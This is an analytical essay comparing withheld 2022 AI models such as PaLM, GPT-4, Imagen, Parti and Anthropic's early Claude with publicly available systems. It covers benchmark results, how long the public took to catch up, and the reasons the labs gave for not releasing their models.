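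Developers with access to Codex therefore already had a public model that beat PaLM on GSM8K when Google announced PaLM, provided that OpenAI did not improve code-davinci-002 between its release and Google's test. In that test, code-davinci-002 scored five points higher than the 58% Google had announced for PaLM, using the same eight examples.

Most of each model's score came from the prompting method. With ordinary prompts, PaLM solved 17.9% of the GSM8K problems and code-davinci-002 solved 19.7%. The step-by-step examples added 39 points to PaLM's score and 43 to code-davinci-002's. Google kept PaLM private but published the method, so anyone with an account could copy the examples into a prompt and get better results from the best public models.

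Model size still mattered, because chain-of-thought prompting did little or nothing for small models, which wrote fluent but illogical reasoning. The 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM solved 29.9% of the GSM8K problems, about half as many as the full model. When a problem asked how many six-inch pieces can be cut from four feet of wire, the smaller model multiplied four by six and answered 24, while the full model converted the feet to inches first and got 8. OpenAI had not disclosed the size of code-davinci-002, so it isn't clear whether the model that matched PaLM was much smaller or about the same size.

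### Knowledge, reading and programming

Developers want more from a language model than the ability to solve reasoning problems. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares its models with the best published results on other tests. Several of those results came from PaLM or from versions that Google had trained further. These included Flan-PaLM, which Google described in October 2022 and had fine-tuned on many tasks phrased as instructions, and Minerva, which had additional training on mathematical and scientific text.

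| Test | PaLM or a version of it | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 75.2% (Flan-PaLM) | 70.0% | 86.4% |
| ARC, school science | 85.2% (PaLM) | 85.2% | 96.3% |
| WinoGrande, working out what a pronoun refers to | 85.1% (PaLM) | 81.6% | 87.5% |
| DROP, reading with some arithmetic (F1 score) | 70.8 (PaLM) | 64.1 | 80.9 |
| GSM8K | 58.8% (Minerva) | 57.1% | 92.0% |
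| HumanEval, short Python programs | 26.2% (PaLM) | 48.1% | 67.0% |

OpenAI took its rivals' scores from their papers, so the conditions differ. On DROP, for example, PaLM was given one solved example and OpenAI's models were given three. The name GPT-3.5 also covers several models that OpenAI released during 2022, one of which ChatGPT first ran on. The table shows roughly how the systems compared, but not exactly when a model first reached each score.

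PaLM was moderately better than GPT-3.5 at reading comprehension, slightly better at resolving pronouns, and equal on school science. On the exam questions in MMLU, Flan-PaLM was five points ahead of GPT-3.5. OpenAI gives 70.7% as the best few-shot score on MMLU by any outside language model, and that score came from U-PaLM, another version of PaLM with further training. The original PaLM, announced in April, can't have scored higher than that, so it had at most a one-point lead over GPT-3.5.

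GPT-3.5, the public model, was well ahead of PaLM in programming. It solved 22 percentage points more of the problems in HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. Narang and Chowdhery had reported that PaLM was on a par with a 12-billion-parameter Codex model, which was older and smaller than code-davinci-002. They were impressed that PaLM had matched it after training on a fiftieth as much Python code, but this efficiency was little help to programmers. Google also had PaLM-Coder, a version fine-tuned on Python, which could repair 82.1% of a set of broken C programs so that they compiled, against a previous best of 71.7%. PaLM-Coder would probably have narrowed the gap on HumanEval too.

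Outside developers could also get better results from the public models by building on them. One method, CodeT, has a model write several programs for a problem, along with tests, and uses the tests to choose among the programs. With GPT-3.5, it scored 65.8% on HumanEval, almost as high as GPT-4's score from a single attempt.

PaLM led GPT-3.5 on two tests, WinoGrande and DROP. OpenAI released GPT-4, which beat PaLM on both, in March 2023, so developers had a model at least as good on these tests within about eleven months of PaLM's announcement. They may have had an equally good one sooner if the different test conditions explain part of PaLM's lead.

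### Gopher, Chinchilla and the spread of GPT-3's abilities

DeepMind had been ahead of the public models for longer than its announcements suggested. It described Gopher in December 2021, but the model dates from December 2020. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies that Ben Cottier completed in late 2022, therefore counts seven months from the GPT-3 paper to the first better model. GPT-3 was still in private beta in December 2020, and almost nobody outside DeepMind knew that Gopher existed.

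Cottier estimates that DeepMind could have published its paper about nine months earlier if it had written up the work as quickly as possible, and that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months earlier. Both laboratories seem to have waited partly because they did not want access to such powerful models to spread quickly.

Because of this delay, how long developers took to match Gopher depends heavily on whether one counts from the model's date or its announcement. Neither Google's nor OpenAI's tables compare Gopher directly with OpenAI's newer models. But PaLM beat Gopher and the other earlier large models on nearly all of Google's English tests, and code-davinci-002 was about as good as PaLM at reasoning. So code-davinci-002 probably reasoned at least as well as Gopher. If it was the first API model to do so, developers caught up three months after DeepMind announced Gopher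 and fifteen months after the model's date.

Chinchilla, which DeepMind described in March 2022, was important mainly for how DeepMind had trained it. It had a quarter of Gopher's parameters but used similar compute, so by the rule of thumb $C \approx 6ND$ it must have trained on about four times as much text:

$$6 \times \frac{N}{4} \times 4D = 6ND.$$

Chinchilla was smaller than Gopher but trained on more text, and it did better, which meant that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they used. PaLM had the same problem, with about 1.4 training tokens per parameter, slightly fewer than GPT-3's 1.7. Cottier estimates that a developer using Chinchilla's ratio of text to parameters could match GPT-3 with about a third of the compute. A competitor could probably have matched PaLM with much less than eight times GPT-3's compute, so the raw compute figures make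 PaLM's lead look harder to close than it was.

Google and DeepMind already had the chips, engineers and text to build a model like GPT-3 in 2020. In Cottier's view, they lacked only the knowledge of how useful such models were and how predictably they would improve with size. Once the GPT-3 paper had shown this, they built Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM. For everyone else, the main obstacle was the cost of compute, followed by the shortage of people who knew how to train such models.

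Meta set out to replicate GPT-3 and succeeded in May 2022 with OPT-175B. Cottier estimates that OPT-175B's final training run cost about $1.7 million, less than GPT-3's $12 million largely because newer chips were more efficient. Including failed attempts and preliminary experiments, he puts the totals at $6 million for OPT-175B and $49 million for GPT-3. These figures are rough, and his range for GPT-3's total is $15 million to $130 million.

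OPT-175B also gave researchers their first access to the weights of a model comparable to GPT-3, 23 months after the GPT-3 paper. It was about two percentage points less accurate than GPT-3 on average across the 14 tests run on both models. Researchers had to apply for the weights, and Cottier estimates that hundreds or thousands could get approval. The research collaboration BigScience released BLOOM that summer, and anyone could download it.

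In mid-November 2022 Cottier was 90% confident that there was still no model clearly better than GPT-3 that anyone could download immediately. The closest was GLM-130B, from Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu. Developers with API access could use a model about as good as PaLM for reasoning, but researchers who wanted to study or retrain a model were limited to ones about as capable as the best of 2020. Cottier warns that he generalises from a small number of cases and that many of his estimates could be off by a large factor. His finding about downloadable models depends less on such estimates than his cost figures do.

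### OpenAI's unreleased GPT-4

OpenAI had a stronger model of its own by then. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, three months before ChatGPT came out with a weaker model. Outside experts began testing GPT-4 that month, and more than 50 eventually took part. OpenAI released it in March 2023, about seven months after training ended.

GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by more than PaLM or its later versions did on each of the six tests in the table above. Its lead was 16 points on MMLU, compared with Flan-PaLM's 5, and 17 points on DROP, compared with PaLM's 7. On HumanEval, GPT-4 led by 19 points, while PaLM scored below GPT-3.5. OpenAI also translated MMLU into 26 languages, and in 24 of them GPT-4 scored higher than the best previous model had in English.

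The GSM8K result needs more caution because OpenAI trained GPT-4 on some of that test's training problems. GPT-4 may therefore have had practice with this type of problem, and its 33-point lead over Minerva probably overstates the difference in general mathematical ability. This objection doesn't apply in the same way to the other five tests, but OpenAI ran those itself, and outsiders could not check the model until its release.

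GPT-4 also may not have been this good in August 2022, since OpenAI published the scores seven months later. But OpenAI ran these tests on the pre-trained base model, before the human feedback that made GPT-4 easier to use. It also found that the base model and the finished version did equally well, on average, on multiple-choice exam questions. Most of the ability that the tests measured therefore probably came from the training that finished in August, unless OpenAI continued to train the base model afterwards.

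A base model that scores well still needs a lot of work before it is a usable product. OpenAI found that the expert testers struggled to use the base model effectively, so it gave them early versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. When pressed, one of these versions produced hate speech and content useful for planning attacks. The launch version was better at refusing such requests. On OpenAI's internal tests, it was also 19 percentage points better than the latest GPT-3.5 at avoiding false claims about the world. Part of this improvement came from data OpenAI had collected from earlier models, including ChatGPT, so the work could not have been complete in November.

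OpenAI says it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and repeated revisions before the launch, partly because it worried that a race between developers would lower safety standards and speed up AI development. The work with outside testers supports at least part of this explanation.

GPT-4 was clearly better than the model ChatGPT's first users had, but the difference in everyday use was smaller than some exam results suggest. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of candidates and GPT-3.5 around the bottom 10%. OpenAI also had raters compare the two models' answers to 5,214 prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT or the API. The raters, who did not know which model had written which answer, preferred GPT-4's answer on 70.2% of the prompts.

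PaLM was therefore probably not the strongest withheld language model in November 2022. GPT-4 may not have been either, since Google may have had better unpublished models. But the public knew about PaLM from Google's publications, while OpenAI did not describe GPT-4 until its release, and even then kept the model's size and training compute secret, citing competition and safety. Anyone comparing ChatGPT that November with the best model they had read about would probably have compared it with PaLM.

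## How much better were Imagen and Parti than public image generators?

In May 2022 Google had raters compare pictures from Imagen with those from DALL-E 2, probably the strongest image generator that any outsiders could then use. The raters generally preferred Imagen, most clearly when the prompt gave several objects different colours or positions, or asked for writing in the picture. Outsiders could not repeat the test because they could not run Imagen, and Google published no such comparison for Parti. Eleven months later, most consumers still could not type a prompt into any version of Imagen, but researchers could download a generator built on its design that scored slightly better than Imagen on the standard automatic test.

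### From a prompt to a picture

Imagen turns prompts into vectors with T5-XXL, a language model with 4.6 billion parameters. Google kept those parameters fixed while training the rest of Imagen. The image models use the whole sequence of vectors while generating an image. Saharia and colleagues also tried giving them a single summary vector for each prompt, which worked noticeably worse.

The model that makes the first small picture has 2 billion parameters. To train it, Google took a picture *x* with its caption *c*, mixed in random noise *ε*, and adjusted the model to recover the original picture. The training minimises the average of

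$$w_t\,\lVert \hat{x}(\alpha_t x + \sigma_t \epsilon,\; c) - x \rVert^2,$$

where *x̂* is the model's guess at the clean picture, *αₜ* and *σₜ* set the proportions of picture and noise, and *wₜ* gives some noise levels more weight than others. Because it learns to clean up pictures at every noise level, the finished model can start from pure noise. Google used about 860 million captioned pictures, slightly over half of them from its own collections and the rest from LAION-400M, a public dataset gathered from the web.

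A high guidance weight makes the picture follow the prompt more closely, but it used to spoil the colours. The model stores each pixel as numbers between −1 and 1, and strong guidance produces many values outside that range. Cutting them off at −1 and 1 leaves garish areas with little detail. Imagen instead finds a value *s* that nearly all the pixels stay within, cuts off anything beyond it, and divides every pixel by *s*. If *s* is 2, pixels at 1.2 and 1.8 become 0.6 and 0.9. Cutting them off at 1 would turn both into 1 and lose the difference between them.

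Two smaller models, with 600 million and 400 million parameters, then enlarge the picture. Google trained them on small pictures with a known amount of noise added, so they learned to correct flaws in their input as well as add detail.

Saharia and colleagues found that enlarging Imagen's language model improved its pictures more than enlarging its image model did. Google had already published the weights of that language model, T5, so anyone who wanted to copy Imagen could download them.

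DALL-E 2 has an extra stage. As *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, explains, it relies on CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained on roughly 650 million captioned pictures to represent pictures and captions as comparable vectors. One model predicts a picture vector *z* from the caption *y*, and another draws the picture *x* from that vector and the caption:

$$p(x \mid y) = p(x \mid z, y)\;p(z \mid y).$$

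Saharia and colleagues trained Imagen-style models with two text encoders, CLIP and T5-XXL. The two versions did about equally well on simple captions, but on harder prompts raters preferred the T5-XXL version in every category. This suggests that much of Imagen's advantage came from understanding complicated sentences better, and that people who typed simple prompts would have noticed less of that advantage.

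*Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* describes Parti's tokenizer, which divides a 256-by-256-pixel picture into a 32-by-32 grid of patches and replaces each patch with a token, the nearest entry in a learned list. A model with 20 billion parameters predicts the tokens for a prompt, the second half of the tokenizer turns them back into pixels, and a small network enlarges the result. In Google's tests, Parti generated 16 pictures for each prompt and a separate model chose the one that best matched the text, much as Meena had generated 20 replies and sent one.

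### FID scores

Google's main automatic measure for both models was the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares a large set of generated pictures with a large set of real ones. Google used 30,000 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with short descriptions. An image-recognition network called Inception converts each picture into a list of numerical features. The test then summarises the features of the real pictures by their mean *μᵣ* and covariance *Σᵣ*, does the same for the generated pictures (*μ_g* and *Σ_g*), and calculates

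$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right).$$

A lower score is better. For example, if the only feature had a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in the real photographs, and a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 3 in the generated pictures, the FID would be (6 − 5)² + (3 − 2)² = 2. These are the published scores for models that had not trained on COCO, with two sets of real photographs for comparison.

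| Source of the pictures | Who could use it in June 2022 | FID |
|---|---|---|
| GLIDE, full version | OpenAI | 12.24 |
| DALL-E 2 | People whom OpenAI had invited | 10.39 |
| Parti, 3 billion parameters | Google | 8.10 |
| Imagen | Google | 7.27 |
| Parti, 20 billion parameters | Google | 7.23 |
| Real photographs that a search program matched to the captions | | 17.97 |
| Random real photographs from COCO | | 2.47 |

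Imagen's score was about three points better than DALL-E 2's. Its lead over the models that researchers could download was probably five points or more, since OpenAI had not released even the full version of GLIDE. The 0.04 difference between Imagen and Parti is not meaningful, especially since Parti's pictures were each selected from 16 drafts, while Imagen's were random samples.

FID also does not check whether a picture matches its caption, and it does not reliably measure realism. The search program in the table returned genuine photographs, yet it scored far worse than DALL-E 2. Parti's developers blame repetition, because the program often chose the same photograph for similar captions. Raters who compared these photographs with Parti's pictures found the photographs more realistic 54.8% of the time. Google's two papers also give different scores for the first DALL-E, from 2021, with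 17.89 in one and about 28 in the other.

Saharia and colleagues therefore also asked people to judge the images. Shown an Imagen picture beside the original COCO photograph, raters chose Imagen's as more photorealistic 39.5% of the time, where 50% would mean they could not tell the difference. Excluding captions that mentioned people raised the figure to 43.9%. Imagen scored 91.4 out of 100 for how well its pictures matched their captions, and the real photographs scored 91.9. This left so little room for improvement that tests using COCO's simple captions could hardly show which of the best generators understood language better.

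### The DrawBench comparison with DALL-E 2

Saharia and colleagues wrote and collected about 200 prompts in 11 categories for a harder test, DrawBench. Some specify colours ("A black apple and a green backpack"), numbers of objects or positions. Others include rare words, misspellings or text to be written in the picture, or describe unlikely scenes such as a horse riding an astronaut.

For each prompt, a rater saw eight pictures from Imagen and eight from DALL-E 2. The rater chose the set of higher quality and the set that better matched the prompt, or answered that neither was preferable. Google used 25 raters for each of the 11 categories, 275 in all. They preferred Imagen for quality in every category and clearly preferred it for matching the prompt in seven. Imagen's lead was especially large for colours, positions, written text, detailed descriptions and a set of prompts from the first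 DALL-E paper. Neither generator did well on the unlikely scenes, though Imagen more often produced at least some pictures that matched the prompt.

This result is more credible because Google did not pick out Imagen's best pictures and OpenAI's researchers agreed to the use of DALL-E 2's pictures. Google did not screen out careless raters, but their random answers would normally make Imagen's lead look smaller.

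The choice of prompts is a bigger problem. Two of the categories came from an early critique of DALL-E 2 and from a Reddit forum about it, so they may have favoured any other generator. Saharia and colleagues do not name either among the categories with the largest leads, so these two probably did not decide the result. But they also gave colours and written text a category each, and they say OpenAI had already acknowledged in its paper, *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), that DALL-E 2 was weak at both. A test with more categories for painting styles or portraits might have produced a smaller lead.

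Google also compared Imagen with GLIDE, OpenAI's older generator. Imagen won on image quality in ten categories and on matching the prompt in eight. GLIDE was considerably better than DALL-E 2 at giving each object the right colour, so Imagen's lead over DALL-E 2 on such prompts partly reflects a particular weakness in DALL-E 2.

The evidence for Parti is thinner. Google created another set of more than 1,600 prompts, PartiPrompts, but used it to compare Parti with the photograph search program and with a smaller Parti. Raters preferred the full model to the version with 3 billion parameters 62.7% of the time for matching the prompt and 56.8% for realism, so most of the quality did not depend on the largest size. The only rival generator in the human tests was XMC-GAN, an older public model, which raters found less realistic than Parti 91.7% of the time. But XMC-GAN had a slightly better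 FID on a set of longer captions, 14.12 against 15.97, because it had trained on captions of that kind. Parti's developers warn against relying on FID alone, but they offer little other measured evidence that Parti was better than DALL-E 2.

The Parti paper also describes the model's failures. When asked for ten red apples, Parti drew 8, 10, 9, 9, 9, 8, 11 and 6 in its eight top-ranked images. It usually chose between left and right at random, and it drew bananas when the prompt said that a plate had none. WordsEye, a 2001 program that built scenes from hand-written rules, could handle counts and positions precisely, though it could draw far fewer things. A public competitor could therefore have done better than either Google model on some prompts.

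### How long the public took to catch up

By the usual accounts, Midjourney opened its beta to everyone on 12 July 2022, Stable Diffusion's weights came out on 22 August, and OpenAI dropped the waiting list for DALL-E 2 in September. By then, Google had still not let outsiders enter their own prompts into Imagen.

It is harder to say whether any of these matched Imagen. In November, The Verge judged Imagen's pictures equal in quality to those of DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, in an article that techyes' *Google text to image ai model imagen test kitchen app* (2022) reproduces. If that is right, people with access to DALL-E 2 in May already had a generator as good as Imagen, anyone able to run Stable Diffusion had one about three months later, and other consumers had one after about four months. But this was a journalist's impression of a model that outsiders could not test freely, and it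 conflicts with Google's results, in which Imagen beat DALL-E 2. Both could be partly true, since Imagen's advantage was greatest on prompts that casual users might rarely write.

Independent tests from the time covered only the public generators. *Human Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models on a Multi-Task Benchmark* (2022) had 20 students rate DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion on 90 prompts. DALL-E 2 scored higher on counting (65.7% against 54.4%) and faces (81.7% against 70.2%), and the two were about equal on shapes. If Imagen beat DALL-E 2, and DALL-E 2 was slightly better than Stable Diffusion, then Imagen was probably also better than Stable Diffusion was at release. This inference is uncertain because the two comparisons used different prompts and raters, and OpenAI may have changed DALL-E 2 between them.

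Google had published its prompts, so others could use them to test models they had access to. In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), raters judged that Stable Diffusion followed the DrawBench prompts better than GLIDE did, with pictures of comparable quality. The study also found that automatic measures disagreed with human ratings on COCO, which is another reason to treat FID cautiously. By July 2023, the developers of a newer version of Stable Diffusion were using PartiPrompts to compare it with Midjourney. Raters chose the new version in 54.9% of 17,153 comparisons, according to *SDXL* (2023). These comparisons did not include Google's own models.

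DeepFloyd IF was the closest thing to a public Imagen. European Open Source AI Index's *DeepFloyd* dates it to April 2023. A laboratory within Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, built it on Imagen's design, with a frozen T5-XXL encoder, a model that generates a small picture and two models that enlarge it. The developers' page is titled "Imagen Free". The largest version has 4.3 billion parameters, according to *Holistic Evaluation of Text-To-Image Models* (2023), more than Imagen's three image models combined. The Decoder's *DeepFloyd IF is a crazy good text to image model* reports that the team trained it on about 1.2 billion pictures from LAION-5B, a larger successor to the public dataset that Google had used.

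DeepFloyd reported an FID of 6.66 on COCO for its IF model, better than Imagen's 7.27 and Parti's 7.23. This is the only measured match between a public system and either Google model on the same test. A public system therefore matched Imagen on FID after at most eleven months and Parti after at most ten. Like Google, DeepFloyd tested its own model, and a lead of 0.6 points is weak evidence of how people would judge the pictures. But DeepFloyd IF used the same kind of text encoder that had helped Imagen with difficult prompts, so it probably shared some of that strength.

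Stability AI released the model under a licence for non-commercial research and said it intended to make the model fully open later. Eleven months is therefore a reasonable upper estimate of how long researchers waited for an equally good generator. Consumers may have had one sooner or later than that, and the available tests don't show which.

### The reasons Google gave for not releasing them

Saharia and colleagues spend much of their conclusion explaining why Google would not release Imagen's code or a public demonstration. Their first concern was misuse, including harassment and misinformation. They were also concerned about the training data. Google had filtered part of it to remove pornography and toxic language, but an outside audit of LAION-400M, which was also used, had found pornographic images, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. Imagen's language model was trained on largely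 unfiltered web text and could pass its biases on to the images.

Google's tests had already found that Imagen drew people less convincingly than other subjects, tended to give them lighter skin, and often followed Western gender stereotypes when it drew people in different professions. Researchers had few established methods for measuring such biases in image generators. Saharia and colleagues said they would look for a way to open the model to outside auditing without allowing unrestricted access. On Imagen's project page, Google Research ruled out public use "without further safeguards in place".

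Parti's developers gave similar reasons and added that the model produced sexual or otherwise unsuitable images in some contexts after they trained it on LAION-400M. They had filtered their main training data heavily, but used LAION-400M in a later stage because it improved the results. They also worried about deepfakes, since people might mistake the pictures for real photographs. Because of these concerns, they often used animals instead of people in their examples, such as raccoons in top hats and a wombat with a laptop. For future work, they proposed filters on prompts and pictures, and invisible watermarks.

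These concerns were specific, and Google had evidence for several of them, but they don't show that release was impossible. OpenAI faced many of the same risks with DALL-E 2 and chose to widen access in stages. Once Stable Diffusion was available to download, Google could not protect the public from such pictures by withholding its own models. Outsiders who wanted to audit Imagen for bias had to rely on Google's brief description of its preliminary tests.

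### When people could use Imagen

Google's project page let visitors make pictures by clicking on a few fixed words. They could choose a photograph or an oil painting, one of five animals, and a few clothes, activities and places. These choices allowed 360 prompts, none of which included a person. TechRadar's *I tried Google's text-to-image AI, and I was shocked by the results* describes some of the pictures as uncanny and agrees with Google's decision to hold the model back.

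On 2 November 2022, 9to5Google's *AI Test Kitchen adding text-to-image demos as Google releases short stories* (2022) listed two Imagen demonstrations, City Dreamer and the monster-building game Wobble, as coming soon to Google's testing app. In City Dreamer, users chose a theme such as pumpkins or denim. Imagen then drew buildings in that theme, all from the raised angle of a city-building computer game, according to Slashdot's *Google's Text-To-Image AI Model Imagen Is Getting Its First (Very Limited) Public*. Users also had to join a waiting list and receive an email before they could log in, as Digital Camera World's *Google's AI text-to-image generator is ready for public testing* explains.

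The later stages are in the table below. The entries without a source give commonly reported dates.

| Date | Who could use Imagen | What they could do | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Anyone with a browser | Combine fixed words on the project page | Google Research |
| November 2022 (announced) | Approved testers | Design cities and monsters within set limits | 9to5Google |
| May 2023 | Selected Google Cloud customers | Write their own prompts, in a preview | |
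| October 2023 | People in the United States who joined an experimental version of Google Search | Write their own prompts | |
| December 2023 | Approved Google Cloud customers | Use a second version, Imagen 2 | |
| February 2024 | Users of the chatbot Bard in most countries | Use Imagen 2 | |

Selected businesses waited about a year after the paper before they could use Imagen in their own work. Consumers waited almost seventeen months for the experiment in Google Search and twenty months for general access through Bard. These waits were for later versions of Imagen, and Google apparently never opened the May 2022 version to everyone. No public release of Parti is known.

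Google opened a chatbot to consumers within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but it did not put Imagen in Bard until fourteen months after ChatGPT came out. ChatGPT therefore did not end the withholding at once. Competition in image generation had also started before ChatGPT. Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2 were already open to the public, while Google had offered only two narrow demonstrations.

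## What did Anthropic hold back in 2022, and why?

Anthropic had a working chatbot several months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but kept it from the public. Its leaders have since said they feared starting a race between AI companies. It is less clear how far ahead the chatbot was. In the only independent test of an Anthropic model from 2022, the model ranked below one that any developer could already pay to use through OpenAI.

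### When the first Claude existed

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in early 2021. *Core views on AI safety*, which Anthropic published on 8 March 2023, dates the training of the first Claude to the spring of 2022. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile in TIME, instead says the company finished Claude that summer, about three months before ChatGPT, which points to late August. Ben Mann, one of the founders, has described an early version that friends and family used in Slack, a workplace messaging program. A few outsiders therefore had access before the launch, but his account does not settle the date.

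Both dates may be right. Anthropic was retraining its assistants about once a week in early 2022, so it could have had a first version in spring and the version that impressed the staff in late summer. If the two accounts describe the same version, Anthropic's date deserves more weight because the company gave it within a year of the event.

The release lag depends heavily on which date is used. Claude launched in March 2023, ten to twelve months after spring 2022 but six to seven months after late August. On Perrigo's dates, then, Anthropic withheld Claude for about as long as OpenAI withheld GPT-4 over the same period, but OpenAI released a weaker chatbot to the public in the meantime.

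### How Anthropic trained its assistants

Anthropic's own papers are the best contemporary evidence of what it had. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, April 2022) described chat assistants with up to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers talked to them and saw two possible replies at every turn. In one task, the workers asked for help with writing, questions or plans and picked the more helpful reply. In the other, they tried to provoke the assistant into harmful replies, such as help planning a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful one.

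Anthropic used these choices for RLHF. The model that predicts people's judgements, which Anthropic calls a preference model, gives each reply a score *r*. In the usual form of the method, the scores of replies A and B translate into a prediction of which one people will choose:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(r_B - r_A)}.$$

If A scores one point more than B, the predicted chance that people will choose A is about 73%. After each round of training, Anthropic gave the improved assistant back to the crowdworkers and collected new comparisons for the next round.

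This was close to how OpenAI had trained InstructGPT, its instruction-following version of GPT-3, and later trained ChatGPT. The main difference, according to Bai and colleagues, was that OpenAI had not trained InstructGPT to be harmless. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. Assistants trained only to be helpful were far easier to talk into harmful answers, while too much caution made replies safe but useless.

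Anthropic also hired professional writers to write an assistant's side of a conversation. Crowdworkers preferred the model's replies to the writers' about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues ask readers to treat this result cautiously, since the test was not adversarial and may not represent real tasks. The test also didn't compare the assistant with public systems. The team tried the assistant on prompts from the InstructGPT and LaMDA papers, generating 17 answers to each and printing the one its preference model ranked in the middle. This is fairer than printing the best answer, but readers had to compare the samples by eye.

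By the standards of the time these were not huge models. *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue of language models, gives the training text for the Anthropic family as 400 billion tokens and lists no licence or link for any of the models. By the rule of thumb $C \approx 6ND$, the largest one took

$$6 \times (5.2 \times 10^{10}) \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \approx 1.2 \times 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP},$$

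about 40% of GPT-3's training compute and a twentieth of PaLM's. Anything special about the assistant probably came from the human feedback more than from size. Bai and colleagues found that this feedback raised the scores of their 13- and 52-billion-parameter models on most standard tests, whereas smaller models got worse.

In December 2022 Anthropic described another method in *Constitutional AI*. It starts with an assistant that human feedback has made helpful but not harmless. A language model then criticises the assistant's answers and makes the judgements about harm that crowdworkers used to make. Anthropic published the paper within weeks of ChatGPT's release, so it must have done most of the work before ChatGPT came out. This supports its later claim that it spent 2022 on safety research, although it could have done that research and sold access to Claude too.

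Anthropic withheld the model but published much of the method, along with the crowdworkers' comparisons of responses for helpfulness. A competitor with a good language model and money to hire crowdworkers could have built something similar from the April paper. OpenAI did not need the paper because it had already built InstructGPT.

### What Stanford's test found

In November 2022 a Stanford group published *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), a comparison of 30 language models from 12 organisations (Liang, Bommasani et al., 2022). The group gave the models the same prompts, normally with five solved examples, and released all the prompts and answers. Anthropic let the group test Anthropic-LM v4-s3, a 52-billion-parameter model that the public could not use, but the group could not get access to PaLM, LaMDA or Gopher. As a result, there is better independent evidence about Anthropic's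 withheld model than about any of Google's.

The group ranked the models by how often each one beat another on the same test, across 16 main sets of tasks. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which had been on sale since March, won more than 90% of these comparisons for accuracy. TNLG v2, a closed model from Microsoft and Nvidia with 530 billion parameters, came second. Anthropic's model was a close third at about a tenth the size of TNLG v2, which Liang and colleagues attribute to training with human feedback.

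The results on particular tests were less flattering to Anthropic. Where the study gives only a limit, the table does the same.

| Test | text-davinci-002 | TNLG v2 | Anthropic, 52 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common misconceptions | 62.0% | at most 36.2% | 36.2% |
| NaturalQuestions, answered from memory | at least 38.5% | 38.5% | 28.7% |
| WikiFact, recall of facts | at least 34.3% | 34.3% | 22.3% |
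| GSM8K, school mathematics | 35.0% | at most 16% | at most 16% |
| Invented reasoning problems in plain English | 65.1% | at most 29.4% | at most 29.4% |
| BBQ, questions that test for social bias | 89.5% | 44.9% | at most 40% |

Developers could rent a model that scored 26 points higher on TruthfulQA than the one Anthropic was withholding. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the lead was at least 19 points, and OpenAI's code-davinci-002 scored higher still, at 52.1%. Researchers who needed open weights had weaker options, because Anthropic's model ranked above all ten downloadable models in the study.

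These scores depend on the format of the questions. When Liang and colleagues asked the downloadable model OPT-175B about each possible answer separately, it got 79.1% on a test of common sense called HellaSwag. When they listed the choices together, as in an exam, it got 30.2%. A different format might have moved Anthropic's model up or down several places, but format alone probably doesn't explain gaps of 20 or 30 points on tests as different as these. HELM also didn't measure long conversations, which Anthropic had trained its assistants for. Anthropic's model could take in 8,192 tokens at once, about twice as many as text-davinci-002, but short exam questions use little of that capacity.

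It is also unclear how closely this model was related to Claude. Liang and colleagues trace it to Anthropic's research on assistants, and it had the same number of parameters as the largest assistant in the April paper, so it was probably a predecessor of Claude or a closely related model. The Claude that Anthropic launched may have been larger, and it had more time for training. HELM therefore does not show that Claude was worse than text-davinci-002, but it makes it harder to believe that Claude had a large, general lead over OpenAI's public models.

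Perrigo writes that the new chatbot was far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had been OpenAI's vice president for research, so he knew GPT-3 well. His impression and Stanford's scores can both be right if Claude's strength was conversation. Consumers had no comparable assistant in the summer of 2022, whatever developers could build through an API, and an employee who chatted with Claude would have noticed the difference at once.

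### The reasons Anthropic gave

The 2022 papers describe Anthropic's models but do not explain why the public could not use them. Anthropic first gave an explanation in its March 2023 statement, in a passage about avoiding anything that would speed up progress in AI capabilities. It said it had decided to prioritize using Claude for safety research over deploying it publicly. Elsewhere in the statement, Anthropic warned that competitive races could lead companies or countries to deploy untrustworthy systems, but it did not say in 2023 that it had held Claude back to prevent a race.

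Amodei later said in Perrigo's profile that he had wanted to avoid triggering a race towards bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. He suspected he had been right but called the matter "not totally clear-cut". He was more definite in February 2026 on the Indian podcast *WTF Is*, where, according to NDTV, he said that releasing Claude early might have set off an arms race and left too little time to build such systems safely. He thought the world had "probably" gained a few months and that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI.

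The explanation became clearer over time, and it benefits Anthropic. Its executives told Perrigo that a reputation for safety would help keep the company independent. A company with roughly 50 employees might also have had more ordinary reasons not to launch a mass-market chatbot in 2022, such as the cost of running it or the work needed to turn it into a product. None of these accounts shows that such reasons decided the matter, but Amodei's recollections can't rule them out.

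A conversation from before ChatGPT's release gives some support to his version. A forum commenter later recalled discussing Anthropic's plans with Amodei in late October 2022 and coming away believing that the company would train leading models for research but give outsiders access only to second-best ones. The commenter wrote this from memory afterwards, but was outside the company and was describing a conversation held while Anthropic was keeping Claude back.

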